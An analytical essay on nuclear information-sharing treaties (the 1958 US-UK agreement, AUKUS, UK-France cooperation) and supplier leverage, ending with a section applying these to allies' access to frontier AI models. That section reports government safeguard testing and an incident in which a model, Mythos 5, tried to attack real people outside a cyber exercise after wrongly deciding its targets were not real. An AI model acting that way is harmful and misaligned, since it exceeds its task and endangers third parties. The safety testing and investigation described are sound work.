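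Some Australians want to abandon the plan. An independent inquiry reported on 4 November after receiving more than 1,000 submissions. Its five commissioners included Peter Garrett, a former minister, and Chris Barrie, a former head of the armed forces. The inquiry called AUKUS the "worst, riskiest and most costly defense decision" by any Australian government and judged the delivery dates "most likely" unachievable, according to Xinhua's *Inquiry urges Australian gov’t to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026). The government has not changed its plans. Marles said in October that the first submarine was still on track for the early 2030s.

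### What each side takes on with a sealed reactor

Once British industry could make its own reactors, the United States could let it work independently. Australia will never reach that point under the present treaty. It can build the hulls, but every SSN-AUKUS it builds will need a British reactor, and only the United Kingdom and the United States can provide the fuel.

This dependence has some advantages for Australia, which avoids the cost of an enrichment plant and a fuel factory and can start with a type of reactor that the American navy has operated for years. In return, Australia accepts the suppliers' security rules, including American standards for every computer system that handles propulsion information. It must also indemnify the suppliers against nuclear accidents, but not for anything that happens to a used American submarine before the handover.

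The suppliers have also taken on long-term obligations. Britain has to make reactors for two navies instead of one. Both suppliers must train Australian crews, keep spare parts available and help solve faults for as long as the submarines run, because Australia will not have the knowledge to do everything alone. A serious accident on an Australian vessel could also damage the suppliers' reputation and make friendly countries reconsider letting reactors into their harbours, which British and American submarines rely on.

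The three governments attached a political understanding to the treaty. Under it, Britain and the United States should not unreasonably withhold information, material or equipment from Australia, the Australian parliamentary committee notes. But the cooperation must not weaken their own forces or reactor programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither promise is legally binding, and the two will be difficult to reconcile if American shipyards are still behind schedule in 2032.

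## Restricting what the recipient may pass on

Australian engineers and sailors will hold much secret information about reactors, though not how to make submarine fuel. Britain has held American weapon secrets since 1958. Both countries have other allies, hire contractors and employ foreigners, so the United States has always made them promise not to pass on what they receive.

The table compares the promises in three texts: the UK Government's *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence* (1958); the 1961 training agreement with France, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed it; and the AUKUS treaty, in the Australian Government's *Agreement for Cooperation Related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

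| Subject | US–UK, 1958 | US–France, 1961 | AUKUS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing information to another country | The supplier must authorise it, or have told the recipient that it already shared the same information there (VII) | As in 1958, but the supplier must also have met its own legal requirements before it authorises anything (VI) | All three governments must agree in writing (IX.C) |
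| Access inside the recipient country | Authorised persons only; the supplier may set categories (VI.C) | As in 1958 (V.C) | As in 1958, plus named agencies, nationality rules and individual vetting (IX, Annex A) |
| Security standard | No weaker than when the agreement began (VI.A) | As in 1958 (V.A) | At least the protection that the originator gives (VIII.B) |
| Derived knowledge | Rights to inventions (IX) | Free use of inventions, which the recipient must also protect (IX) | All conditions on information also cover what derives from it (VI.B) |
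| Leaks | No reporting clause | No reporting clause | Prompt report, investigation and notice to the others (Annex A) |
| When cooperation ends | Restrictions last until both governments end the agreement (XII) | As in 1958 (XI) | Most restrictions continue (XIII.E) |

### Originator consent

Originator consent leaves a recipient free to discuss its own secrets with anyone. Under Article VII of the 1958 agreement, Britain may cooperate on defence with any country, but it needs American permission to pass on classified information that came from the United States. Britain does not need permission if the United States has told it that the other country already has the same information from the Americans. That notice must come from the United States, so a British official who hears only from a French colleague that France already knows something may not confirm it.

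The French agreement of 1961 added a safeguard for Congress. If France wanted to give American training data to a country that had no agreement of its own with the United States, American officials could approve the transfer only after the United States had met every legal requirement for giving that country the data directly. Without this condition, the executive branch could have used one ally to supply another without asking Congress.

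AUKUS requires written agreement from all three governments and drops the exception for information that the other country already has. It makes a separate, limited exception for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The rule is still looser than the one it replaced. The partners' first agreement, printed in the UK Government's *Agreement for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024), banned passing information to any other nation and had no procedure for exceptions. The partners can now let a fourth country see a particular piece of information without amending the treaty.

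With three partners, information can also arrive second-hand. Britain has been building on American reactor technology since it bought Dreadnought's reactor, so some of what it teaches Australia will be American in origin. Under Article II.N of the AUKUS treaty, the United States remains the "Originating Party" for information it gave Britain under the 1958 agreement, even when Britain passes that information to Australia. Australia must then protect it at least as well as the United States does, and the United States can ask for reports on who has received it. Without this rule, the United States would have lost these rights as soon as Britain passed the information on. The rule also protects British secrets that reach Australia through the United States.

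### Nationality, named agencies and security standards

The two older agreements mostly let the recipient choose which people get access. AUKUS instead names the agencies that may authorise people and firms: the Australian Submarine Agency, the British Ministry of Defence and the US Department of Energy. A company therefore cannot get access by persuading a more sympathetic ministry. To see classified reactor information, a person needs more than an ordinary security clearance. The agency must separately approve their access, and their job must require it.

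AUKUS also restricts access by nationality. Nobody may share the information with a citizen of a fourth country unless all three governments agree in writing. A partner also needs consent before it shares another partner's information with a citizen of another partner country. If Australia wanted to show British data to an American engineer working in Adelaide, it would need written consent from Washington. This gives each government a say over which of its own citizens see the information. A dual citizen of Australia and a fourth country still counts as an Australian national, so individual vetting has to catch any conflict of loyalty.

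The 1958 agreement required security at least equal to the standards in force when it took effect. This clause did not oblige Britain to tighten its rules if the United States later tightened its own. Under AUKUS, the recipient must protect information at least as well as the originator does, so the minimum can rise.

AUKUS also has much stricter rules on leaks. Anyone who learns of a possible loss must report it promptly. The government responsible must investigate at once and tell the other two what it finds. Security specialists from each country may visit the others to see how they apply the rules.

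### Knowledge derived from what was shared

Engineers who study a foreign design are more likely to use what they learned in their own work than to pass on the original drawing, which they seldom do. The 1958 agreement deals with such work mainly through its rules on inventions and patents. Its limits on onward transfer apply to information "made available by the other Party", and it is arguable whether that includes a British design that merely draws on an American one.

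Article VI.B of the AUKUS treaty removes most of this doubt by applying every condition on information to whatever "results from or is derived from" it. If an Australian shipyard writes a maintenance manual using British drawings, or a crew measures a pump's noise, the manual and the measurements are as restricted as the drawings. The rules on inventions are also stricter. Australia must give up its rights worldwide, whereas for most inventions Britain gave up its rights only in the supplier's own country. Australia does keep a free licence for government and defence use.

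The treaty has no test for when knowledge stops counting as derived from the shared information. An engineer who spends ten years on reactor pumps will design better pumps for a civilian employer afterwards, and no government can separate that skill from the secrets the engineer learned. The suppliers could claim control over much of what Australia's nuclear engineers ever do if the treaty is read broadly, but a narrow reading would leave valuable knowledge unprotected. The same difficulty would arise if a recipient trained an AI model on another model's outputs.

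### An approved community of firms

Asking permission for every transfer is slow, especially when hundreds of companies work on the same equipment. The UK Government's *Treaty concerning Defense Trade Cooperation* (2007), which took effect in 2012, offers a quicker method, in which the British and American governments approve the people and firms that may take part rather than each shipment. It applies to items on the US Munitions List, the American register of controlled military goods, software and technical data.

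The American side of the "approved community" consists of government agencies and companies eligible to export arms. The British side includes accredited government sites and staff, and private firms that both governments have agreed to list. Employees need security accreditation and a reason to see the item. Within this community, an American company can send a controlled part to a listed British firm without an export licence, and that firm can pass it to another listed firm without American government approval. The items must be for certain purposes, such as joint operations or agreed projects, and the governments can exclude particular technologies.

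Transfers outside the community still need the originator's consent. If a British firm wants to send the part to an unlisted company, even one in Britain, it needs permission from the British government, which will normally want to see American approval first. There are agreed exceptions, such as equipment that British forces use on operations.

The arrangement saves a lot of paperwork but gives the supplier less warning. A licensing official can stop a suspicious shipment before it leaves, whereas under the treaty the governments may notice it only when they check a firm's records. The treaty therefore requires detailed records of every movement and allows checks on how firms use the goods. Either government can also have a British company removed from the list, after consulting the other, if it thinks this serves its national interests, which is a serious threat to a company that depends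 on defence contracts.

### When Britain wants to discuss a warhead with France

Suppose British scientists want to ask their French colleagues how a material in British warheads will age. Article VII allows the conversation if they reveal only British information. If the question would reveal classified American data, they must wait until the United States either authorises the disclosure or confirms that it has already given France the same data.

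It is often hard to tell which data are American. In 1971 the analyst Ian Smart called the British programme an "alloy" of British and American data that would be "almost beyond the wit of man to re-divide". Tertrais (2012) quotes this judgement in *Entente Nucleaire* and thinks it probably still holds. A careful British official will ask Washington when in doubt, so in practice the American veto covers more than Article VII requires.

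The United States has stopped Britain from sharing even trivial information with France. In the early 1970s the French navy was building its first missile submarines and asked the British how they managed living conditions on board. The United States stopped Britain from answering, and the episode became known as the "cornflakes saga". In the early 1990s Britain's agreements with the United States on naval reactors helped prevent joint work with France on attack submarines. Another attempt at cooperation around 1997, which also covered warhead maintenance, met what some French officials called a "glass ceiling".

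Yet in September 1967, according to Tertrais, Britain confirmed that one of France's hydrogen-bomb designs would work, which saved the French considerable time and money. Britain had developed a hydrogen bomb before it saw American designs, so it could argue that this judgement was its own. But by then its scientists had been studying American designs for nine years. If they drew on that knowledge, Article VII applied even to a short answer.

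In 2010 Britain and France found a way to cooperate closely while sharing little data. Both needed to test warhead materials without a nuclear explosion, by setting off conventional explosives and X-raying the result. Under a programme called Teutates, they agreed to share a test facility at Valduc in France and a centre at Aldermaston that develops the X-ray equipment. The UK Government's *Treaty relating to Joint Radiographic/Hydrodynamics Facilities* (2012) sets out the terms.

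The building at Valduc has a British area, a French area and a joint one. Only British staff work in the British area, and British security officials decide who else may enter. Britain runs tests there "without scrutiny" from France, provided the British nuclear safety regulator confirms that they meet the site's safety rules. British-approved aircraft bring in the test components. The waste, which might reveal something about a design, goes back to Britain after processing. France has the same privacy for its tests.

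This largely avoids the Article VII problem because the two countries share a machine and can keep their results to themselves, though they can also choose to exchange results and run joint experiments. Another clause leaves each country's other nuclear agreements unchanged, so Britain still needs American permission to share American information with France. Tertrais adds that the project was easier to agree because Britain had not yet invested much in this area and was not known to be working closely on it with the United States. Some American officials still disapproved. The two countries expected to save hundreds of millions of euros each, but they lose some of the benefit of expert criticism whenever they keep a test private.

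The UK Government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), issued on 10 July, states that British and French nuclear forces are independent "but can be coordinated", and it set up a steering group to coordinate policy, capabilities and operations. IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) notes that France had never said publicly that it could coordinate its nuclear forces with anyone. The group first met in Paris in December 2025. Its members also watched Operation Poker, a demonstration by France's nuclear air force that no foreign officials had seen before, according to the UK Government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025).

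The declaration contains no terms on sharing information, and it could not have changed Article VII, because Britain made that promise to the United States. CSIS's *Northwood Declaration*, written in early 2026, predicts that any work on British systems with American components will need careful coordination with Washington. This will matter more for some projects than others. The two navies could coordinate patrol areas, one of the options IISS suggests, using mostly their own information. Matching their strike plans would be harder, because British plans could reveal how the American-built Trident missile performs.

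### Three failures

India's 1974 nuclear test shows what can happen when a supplier leaves a condition vague, although it did not involve an onward transfer. Canada had supplied a research reactor under a 1956 agreement, and the United States had sold India the heavy water to run it. India promised both governments that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes. Neither government defined "peaceful" or obtained a right to inspect the reactor. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant, and on 18 May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

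Washington and Ottawa had warned India in 1970 and 1971 that they would not accept this interpretation, but by then the reactor had been running for about ten years. Whether or not the test was a breach, India announced it, so nobody had to detect it. Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days. The AUKUS treaty rules out the same argument by banning the use of anything transferred for "any nuclear explosive device", whatever the purpose. It also forbids Australia to reprocess the fuel.

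In the A. Q. Khan case, nobody properly enforced the rules protecting shared technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to jointly develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, and their treaty required them to protect the technology. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor to the Dutch partner. He had only a low-level clearance, yet in late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating secret German documents. His questions made people suspicious, and in 1975 his employer moved him to less sensitive work. That December he left for Pakistan, where he used the designs to build an enrichment programme.

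The public learned of Khan's theft in 1979, from German television. The AUKUS rules on nationality and individual vetting would probably have kept someone like Khan away from the documents, if officials had applied them. They would have been less useful against a spy like Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen with official clearance. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The European partners had no onward-transfer agreement with Pakistan to invoke, because they had never meant to supply Pakistan. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the following year Khan confessed on television.

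Consent clauses also leave a gap when the recipient passes on its own technology. In 1957 France agreed to supply Israel with a large reactor at Dimona, and French companies also helped to build an underground plant for extracting plutonium. The United States had not yet given France any help with its military nuclear programme, so no American consent clause applied, and such a clause would not have covered French technology anyway.

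Some of the French expertise did come from wartime work for an ally. Tertrais recounts that Britain asked Bertrand Goldschmidt, one of the officials who later questioned McCone in Paris, to find a way to extract plutonium. But neither Britain nor the United States had secured a veto over how France later used its scientists' experience. To prevent the sale, they would have needed France to promise not to help any new nuclear state, even with French technology. France accepted that obligation only when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

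France asked Israel to promise that it would use the Dimona reactor only for peaceful purposes. So did Norway, which sold heavy water for the reactor and obtained a right to inspect it, but used that right only once in three decades. American spy planes photographed the site in 1958. After the story reached the newspapers in December 1960, Prime Minister Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that the reactor was for peaceful purposes. By then President de Gaulle's government had tried to withdraw, but it let French companies finish their contracts.

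### What makes a recipient comply

Both AUKUS and the defence trade treaty leave disputes to consultation and rule out any outside tribunal, so a supplier cannot take a recipient to court for breaking one of these promises. The supplier has to detect the breach itself and have some way to penalise the recipient.

Breaches are difficult to detect when the recipient has passed on only information. In the Indian, Khan and Israeli cases, the news came from a government announcement, journalists and spy planes, rather than from any report the recipient owed its supplier. The reporting duties in AUKUS should help with careless contractors and lost documents, but they will do little against a government that deliberately shares a secret, since it is unlikely to report itself.

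A recipient's strongest reason to comply is probably the prospect of future supply. Britain accepted American objections even over life on board a submarine because it had warhead data, missiles and reactor technology to lose. India had less to lose by 1974 because it already had a working reactor and its own plant to extract plutonium. Losing Canadian help slowed its civil nuclear programme but could not undo the nuclear test. A supplier's threat to stop supplying is therefore weakest when the recipient already has what it needs.

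Domestic law matters because treaties bind governments, while many leaks come from individuals. The defence trade treaty puts American items in Britain under the Official Secrets Act, and AUKUS requires governments to write its security rules into their contracts. An employee who sells a secret can then go to prison, provided the authorities can reach them. Khan was in Pakistan, running its enrichment programme, throughout his Dutch court case. A court sentenced him in 1983 to four years for attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not been properly served with the summons.

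## Setting how far the recipient depends on the supplier

A recipient that still needs something from its supplier has a reason to keep its promises. Suppliers therefore tend to hold something back, while recipients try to get enough to continue without further help. The two sides negotiate how dependent the recipient will be, much as they negotiate the price.

A recipient can depend on its supplier for the next delivery, for maintenance or for permission to use what it has. Britain needs the United States to replace its missiles when they wear out and to service them in the meantime, but it doesn't need American permission to fire them. Britain is also buying at least twelve F-35A jets that could carry American nuclear bombs in a crisis, and those bombs would stay under American control, according to the UK government's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent* (2026). Britain would therefore need American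 permission to use them.

A supplier that must approve each use of a weapon can prevent a particular attack. If it controls only maintenance, it can't stop the recipient from acting tomorrow, but it can withhold maintenance and let the recipient's force decay. If it controls only the next delivery, it may wait decades for a chance to use that control.

### Skybolt and the Nassau terms

In 1960 Britain abandoned its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, a missile the Americans were developing for launch from bombers. Skybolt would have kept Britain's V-bombers useful for several more years. Macmillan also let American missile submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland, so each side had something the other wanted.

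President Kennedy then cancelled Skybolt. He met Macmillan at Nassau in December 1962, and their joint statement appears in CVCE's *Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (1962). Kennedy's stated reasons were that Skybolt would be late and over budget, and that the United States had other weapons. None of these reasons concerned British conduct. A recipient waiting for its next delivery can therefore lose it because of the supplier's budget as well as the supplier's displeasure.

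Kennedy offered to keep developing Skybolt if Britain paid half the remaining cost. Macmillan declined because of doubts that the missile would work and uncertainty about its final cost. He also turned down Hound Dog, another American missile for bombers, on technical grounds. He wanted Polaris, a missile launched from submerged submarines.

The United States agreed to supply Britain with Polaris missiles "on a continuing basis", and Britain would build the submarines and warheads itself. In return, Britain would assign the force to NATO and target it according to NATO plans, and both governments would try to create a nuclear force belonging to several NATO members. Britain would use its missiles to defend the alliance, but Macmillan secured an exception for cases where the British government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake".

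The Spectator (1962), a British weekly, pointed out a week later that the effect of the arrangement depended on who judged those interests. If the Americans did, Britain had given up its independent force, but if the British did, putting the submarines into a NATO force did not change much. The statement gives the decision to the British government, so the Americans got a commitment about ordinary circumstances and no veto in an emergency.

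Kennedy offered Polaris to France on similar terms, but the offer was worth less to France than to Britain because France had neither a submarine nor a suitable warhead ready. President de Gaulle refused the offer in January 1963, and France developed its own submarine missiles.

### From Polaris to Trident

The two governments put the Nassau terms into the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963, and British submarines began patrolling with the missiles in 1968. In 1982 the governments extended the agreement to Trident, Polaris's successor, which entered British service in 1994.

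Britain became more dependent on the United States when it replaced Polaris with Trident. It had serviced its Polaris missiles at Coulport in Scotland, but to save money it chose to have Trident serviced at King's Bay, an American submarine base in Georgia. The missiles have to go back every few years so that their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, can maintain them, according to Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025). Britain also buys American aeroshells, the casings that protect a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.

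People disagree about whether Britain owns the missiles. Chatham House writes that Britain purchased them, whereas the physicist Dombey, in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience*, writes that it rents them. *Nuclear Arsenal of the United Kingdom*, an unofficial online profile, describes them as leased from a common American pool. The accounts differ because Britain paid for a certain number of missiles, but its submarines draw them from a stock shared with the US Navy and may get different ones back after servicing. Britain is therefore entitled to missiles from the stock, but it can collect them only at an American base.

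The US Navy also decides how long the missile stays in service. In 2006 Britain expected its Trident missiles to last about 25 years, until around 2019. The US Navy then announced that it would keep its own missiles into the 2040s, and Britain had to decide whether to pay to join in, according to a government reply to Parliament reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *The UK Trident system is fully operationally independent of the US* (2006). Britain joined, and a further American programme is meant to keep the missiles usable until 2084.

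### How independent is the British force?

In 2006, the House of Commons Defence Committee distinguished between two kinds of independence. A country has independence of acquisition if it can make its weapons without foreign help, and independence of operation if it can use them without foreign consent. France had chosen to pay much more for both, while Britain had settled for independence of operation (the Acronym Institute's *House of Commons Defence Committee Recommendations on Trident replacement* (2006)).

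The British government argues that Trident is independent because Britain controls its operation. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, even as part of a NATO response, and the order reaches the submarine through British codes and equipment. The submarines can navigate without GPS, the American satellite navigation system, and the missile never uses it, because it steers by measuring its own movement. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* adds that the United States has no lock-out to block a launch, and that a submarine can stay at sea for months without outside help.

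Most critics answer with arguments about supply and politics. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND 2017) calls it "inconceivable" that Britain would use its weapons without prior American approval. This prediction about how a prime minister would behave could be right even if the technical claims are also right. Dan Plesch's *The Future of Britain's WMD* quotes Admiral Raymond Lygo, who once directed the modernisation of the navy's strategic systems, as expecting the nuclear relationship to keep tying Britain to American policy.

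The two camps also disagree about how long the force would last if American help stopped. The lowest estimate comes from the Trident Commission, an inquiry described in BASIC's *Launch of the Trident Commission’s concluding report* (2014). According to a news story archived by News Sniffer, the commission thought that if the United States withdrew completely, British nuclear capability would probably have a life expectancy "measured in months rather than years". UK Defence Journal estimates that the loss of support would take several years, and perhaps a decade or more, to seriously compromise the force.

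The gap between the two estimates depends partly on what counts as failure. Britain has kept at least one armed submarine at sea at all times since 1969, which takes four boats, a steady flow of parts and a lot of technical support. A complete cut-off might interrupt those patrols quite soon. Keeping one submarine with some working missiles ready to sail in a crisis is a much lower standard, and Britain could probably meet it for longer. The missiles could probably last for years, since they go back for maintenance only every few years, so an estimate in months has to assume that something else fails first. BASIC recruited commission members from both sides of the argument about renewing Trident, which gave them good reason to take the question seriously, but neither figure has been tested in practice.

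Even on the shortest estimate, closing King's Bay would take effect too slowly for Washington to stop Britain from firing a missile in a week-long crisis. A threat to withdraw support therefore does little to address the supplier's fear that an ally will start a nuclear war. It is better suited to influencing Britain's peacetime decisions, when the government has to plan decades ahead.

### Leaving the 1958 agreement

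The Mutual Defence Agreement protects Britain against a sudden formal exit by the United States. The agreement lasts until both governments decide to end it. Either government alone may end Article II, which covers exchanging information, but only with a year's notice and only at the end of a fixed term. The first term ran for ten years from August 1958, and each later term lasts five. If the five-year terms have run without a break, the next end date is August 2028, with notice due by August 2027.

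The notice period protects the recipient less than it appears to, because Article II.B lets the supplier decide which weapon information the recipient needs. American officials could stop sending anything valuable while the article remained in force. Notice periods are more useful against formal withdrawal than against deliberate delay.

Article III bis, which covers nuclear material and weapon parts, used to expire unless the two governments renewed it, most recently every ten years. The UK Government's 2024 amendment removed the words "prior to December 31, 2024" wherever they appeared in the article. *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) shows the old and new wording together and gives the effective date as 14 November 2024, less than seven weeks before the old article would have lapsed.

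Until then, supply would have stopped if either side had done nothing, whereas now it continues unless someone acts to stop it. The change removes a regular occasion for an American president or Congress to ask Britain for something in return. But the United States still promises to transfer enriched uranium only in quantities, at times and on terms "as may be agreed", so it can hold up any shipment by not agreeing to it.

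Britain's Parliament also lost its regular review of the agreement. When Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence described the amendments to the International Agreements Committee partly as "housekeeping", Lord Boateng pressed him until he withdrew the word. Pitt-Rashid conceded that keeping the renewal date would not have greatly disadvantaged Britain, but he did not expect the Americans to react well if Parliament insisted on it. When Boateng asked what would happen if a US president objected to subsidising Britain, Pitt-Rashid replied that this would be a matter for future negotiation.

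The amendment also made several duties outlast the agreement. If cooperation ended and the United States stopped supplying Britain, Britain would still have to protect American information and get American consent before passing it on.

### Leaving AUKUS

The AUKUS treaty runs until 31 December 2075, but any of the three governments can leave with a year's notice. So on paper, the United States can leave AUKUS faster than it can leave its separate agreement with Britain, although Australia is paying for its submarines over three decades.

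The treaty has two recall clauses, neither of which provides for a refund. Under Article VI.H, the United States and Britain may stop cooperating and demand their equipment and nuclear material back if Australia tests a nuclear device, withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its safeguards agreements, or seriously breaches them. American law required part of this clause. According to the Congressional Research Service, agreements of this type must give the United States a right of return if the recipient tests a device or ends its safeguards agreement.

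Article XIII.D is broader. If any party seriously breaches or terminates the treaty, "each other Party" may demand the return or destruction of whatever it supplied, including information. A government that terminates the treaty doesn't gain this right, so the United States could not withdraw and then use the clause to reclaim its submarines. Read literally, though, the clause would let the United States demand its submarines back from Australia if Britain left, even though Australia had done nothing wrong. Under the treaty, a government should consult the others before it leaves or declares a breach.

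A recall would also need Australia's cooperation, because someone would have to sail the submarine to an American or British port, and an Australian government that had just broken its non-proliferation promises might refuse to give the order. The right to recall the submarine would still be useful, because refusing would put Australia plainly in the wrong and give the suppliers grounds to withhold spare parts.

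Another surviving clause may be harder on Australia than the recall. The governments of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that the ban on Australia fuelling its submarines from any other source would continue after the treaty ends. If its suppliers left, Australia could keep running the reactors it had, but it would still be barred from seeking fuel elsewhere.

### The president's certificate

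Australia is most exposed before a submarine arrives, because American law lets the president decide on each sale separately. Congress passed the AUKUS Submarine Transfer Authorization Act in December 2023 as part of its annual defence bill. At least 270 days before a transfer, the president must certify to Congress that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities, is consistent with American foreign policy and security interests, and furthers the AUKUS partnership. The president must also certify that the United States is investing enough in submarine building and maintenance to meet its own needs, and that Australia is ready to host and operate the vessel.

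A president could stop a sale simply by declining to sign, without accusing Australia of anything, and could give the American shortage of submarines as a respectable reason. The first sale is planned for 2032, so the decision will probably fall to whoever wins the 2028 presidential election. By then Australia will have spent years training crews, building docks and paying towards American shipyards. The situation resembles Skybolt, except that Congress has written the supplier's doubts into law in advance, so Australia at least knows the conditions.

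The British-designed submarines do not come under this Act, but Australia will still depend on the United States for them. Commodore Paul Carter, who helps run AUKUS at the Ministry of Defence, told the peers that Britain could not carry out the submarine project without the 1958 agreement, because the new class will contain American technology. A breakdown in relations between Britain and the United States could therefore interrupt supplies to Australia.

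Australia has some leverage too. From 2027, American submarines will operate from a base on its west coast that is well placed for the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. A president who refused the certificate would have to consider how that would affect the base.

### How long each recipient could carry on

The table shows what would happen if the supplier stopped all help tomorrow, assuming that the recipient already has the item and its government wants to keep using it.

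| What the recipient has | What would run short first | How long it could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: warhead designs | American aeroshells, test data and facilities | Decades for the knowledge; new warheads would be slower and dearer |
| France: advice on missiles and warheads, 1970s | Nothing already in service | Indefinitely, with later weapons delayed by up to three to five years on Rumsfeld's estimate |
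| Britain: Trident missiles | Servicing at King's Bay, parts and technical support | Months (Trident Commission) to a decade or more (UK Defence Journal) |
| Australia: a sealed reactor | Spare parts and expert help, long before fuel | Perhaps a few years |
| Britain: American bombs for its F-35A jets | Permission | No time at all |

The Australian figure is only a rough inference, since Australia has no nuclear submarine yet. Its sealed reactors will arrive with fuel for life, which makes them look independent of the suppliers. But Carter said Australia would have "reach-back" to both suppliers, meaning it could call on their experts to help look after the reactors. Without those experts, a careful regulator might order a submarine to stay in port after the first fault that nobody in Australia fully understood, though a government at war might accept the risk and sail anyway.

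Britain's position with warheads is far stronger. Pitt-Rashid thought that doing without American help would probably make the British force more expensive and parts of it more complex, but not impossible. Britain is designing its next warhead, Astraea, at home and is spending £15 billion on warhead work during the present Parliament. Without American help, it would need to learn to make an aeroshell, but it already knows how a warhead works.

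### What the United States has gained from cut-offs

Judging by past cut-offs, suppliers have less leverage over recipients than they or their critics tend to assume. Britain built its own bomb after the complete cut-off of 1946. When Kissinger tried to use nuclear help to improve French behaviour in 1973, the French foreign minister kept criticising him. Kissinger also withheld some intelligence from Britain for a time that year because he was annoyed that Edward Heath's government was coordinating its policy with the rest of the European Community. Heath still kept his distance from Washington during the Middle East war in October.

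The United States gained more at Nassau, although pressuring Britain was not Kennedy's reason for cancelling Skybolt. Macmillan badly needed a replacement, and in return for Polaris he agreed to assign the British force to NATO, where it remains. The Americans also wanted a multinational nuclear force, but the allies argued about it for a few years and then dropped the idea.

The Vietnam War is a good test of whether a dependent ally will obey without being threatened. While Britain was waiting for its Polaris missiles, President Johnson repeatedly asked Harold Wilson to send British troops, even a token force. Wilson refused him on the issue he cared about most, and the missiles still arrived. One refusal doesn't prove that Britain always felt free to refuse, and a government that quietly drops an idea to avoid annoying Washington leaves little evidence.

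The quickest result came in early March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and paused arms deliveries. The British news site Reaction reported that Ukraine's British-made Storm Shadow missiles were thought to have become useless because they relied on American satellite data to find their targets. Within about a week Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its help. Because it had stopped both at once, nobody can tell how much withholding intelligence achieved on its own. Ukraine was also fighting for survival and needed fresh data every day, whereas Britain in 1973 could wait for Kissinger's anger to pass.

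Using leverage on one recipient worries the others. The halt in Ukraine set off a public argument in Britain about Trident, and by June 2026 Defense One's *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (2026) described the wider relationship as "on shaky ground". In March 2026 Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, told Parliament that Britain had to choose between leasing new American missiles on the president's terms and building its own. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, replied that Davey did not know what his plan would cost or how it would work, according to Dombey. Starmer's answer suggests that the United States can demand a lot from Britain while a British missile looks unaffordable, but each threat to cut off supply makes the expense easier to justify.

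## Applying these terms to AI models shared with allies

The United States must give Britain a year's notice before it can formally stop exchanging nuclear information. It gave Britain no notice on 12 June 2026, when it ordered an American company to cut off all foreigners' access to its two newest AI models. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it took effect within hours, whereas closing the American base that services British missiles might take years to disarm Britain.

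How fast a cut-off works depends on what the ally has received. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes a range of access to models, from keeping a model's existence secret to letting anyone download it. Allied governments have four main options within that range: testing a model before release, using it through hosted access, running a copy locked inside secure hardware on their own territory, or holding the weights.

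### Testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Leading developers have voluntarily let it do so before release. Its staff can check whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon, and can then warn ministers and the developer. This access doesn't let the rest of the British government use the model for its own work.

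The tests can go well beyond what the public may do with the models. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes trials of OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Both Astra models broke into a practice network with no deliberately planted weaknesses.

An ally can run such tests without holding the weights, so copying is a small risk. Distillation is possible, but it requires many answers from the model, and the developer would notice. The testers' findings are more sensitive. A reliable way around a model's safeguards would be valuable to criminals once the model had millions of users. Because the supplier cannot take back what the testers have learned, its only recourse is to withhold the next model.

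The closest nuclear arrangement is the 1961 agreement that let French crews learn how to handle an American bomb but not how it was built. An ally's testing also gives the supplier expert criticism, as Aldermaston does for the American laboratories. Before the American company Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the British institute was among the groups that spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

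Testing can also cause accidents. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cyber tests, Mythos 5, a more restricted Anthropic model, tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were not real. They saw similar behaviour in other developers' models. Australia must indemnify its suppliers against most nuclear accidents, and an agreement on testing AI would also need to settle who is liable for accidents.

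In September 2026 Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The company said that only certain American organisations could use the new model, Mythos 5.1. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who explained that Washington wanted to secure American systems first and added, "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

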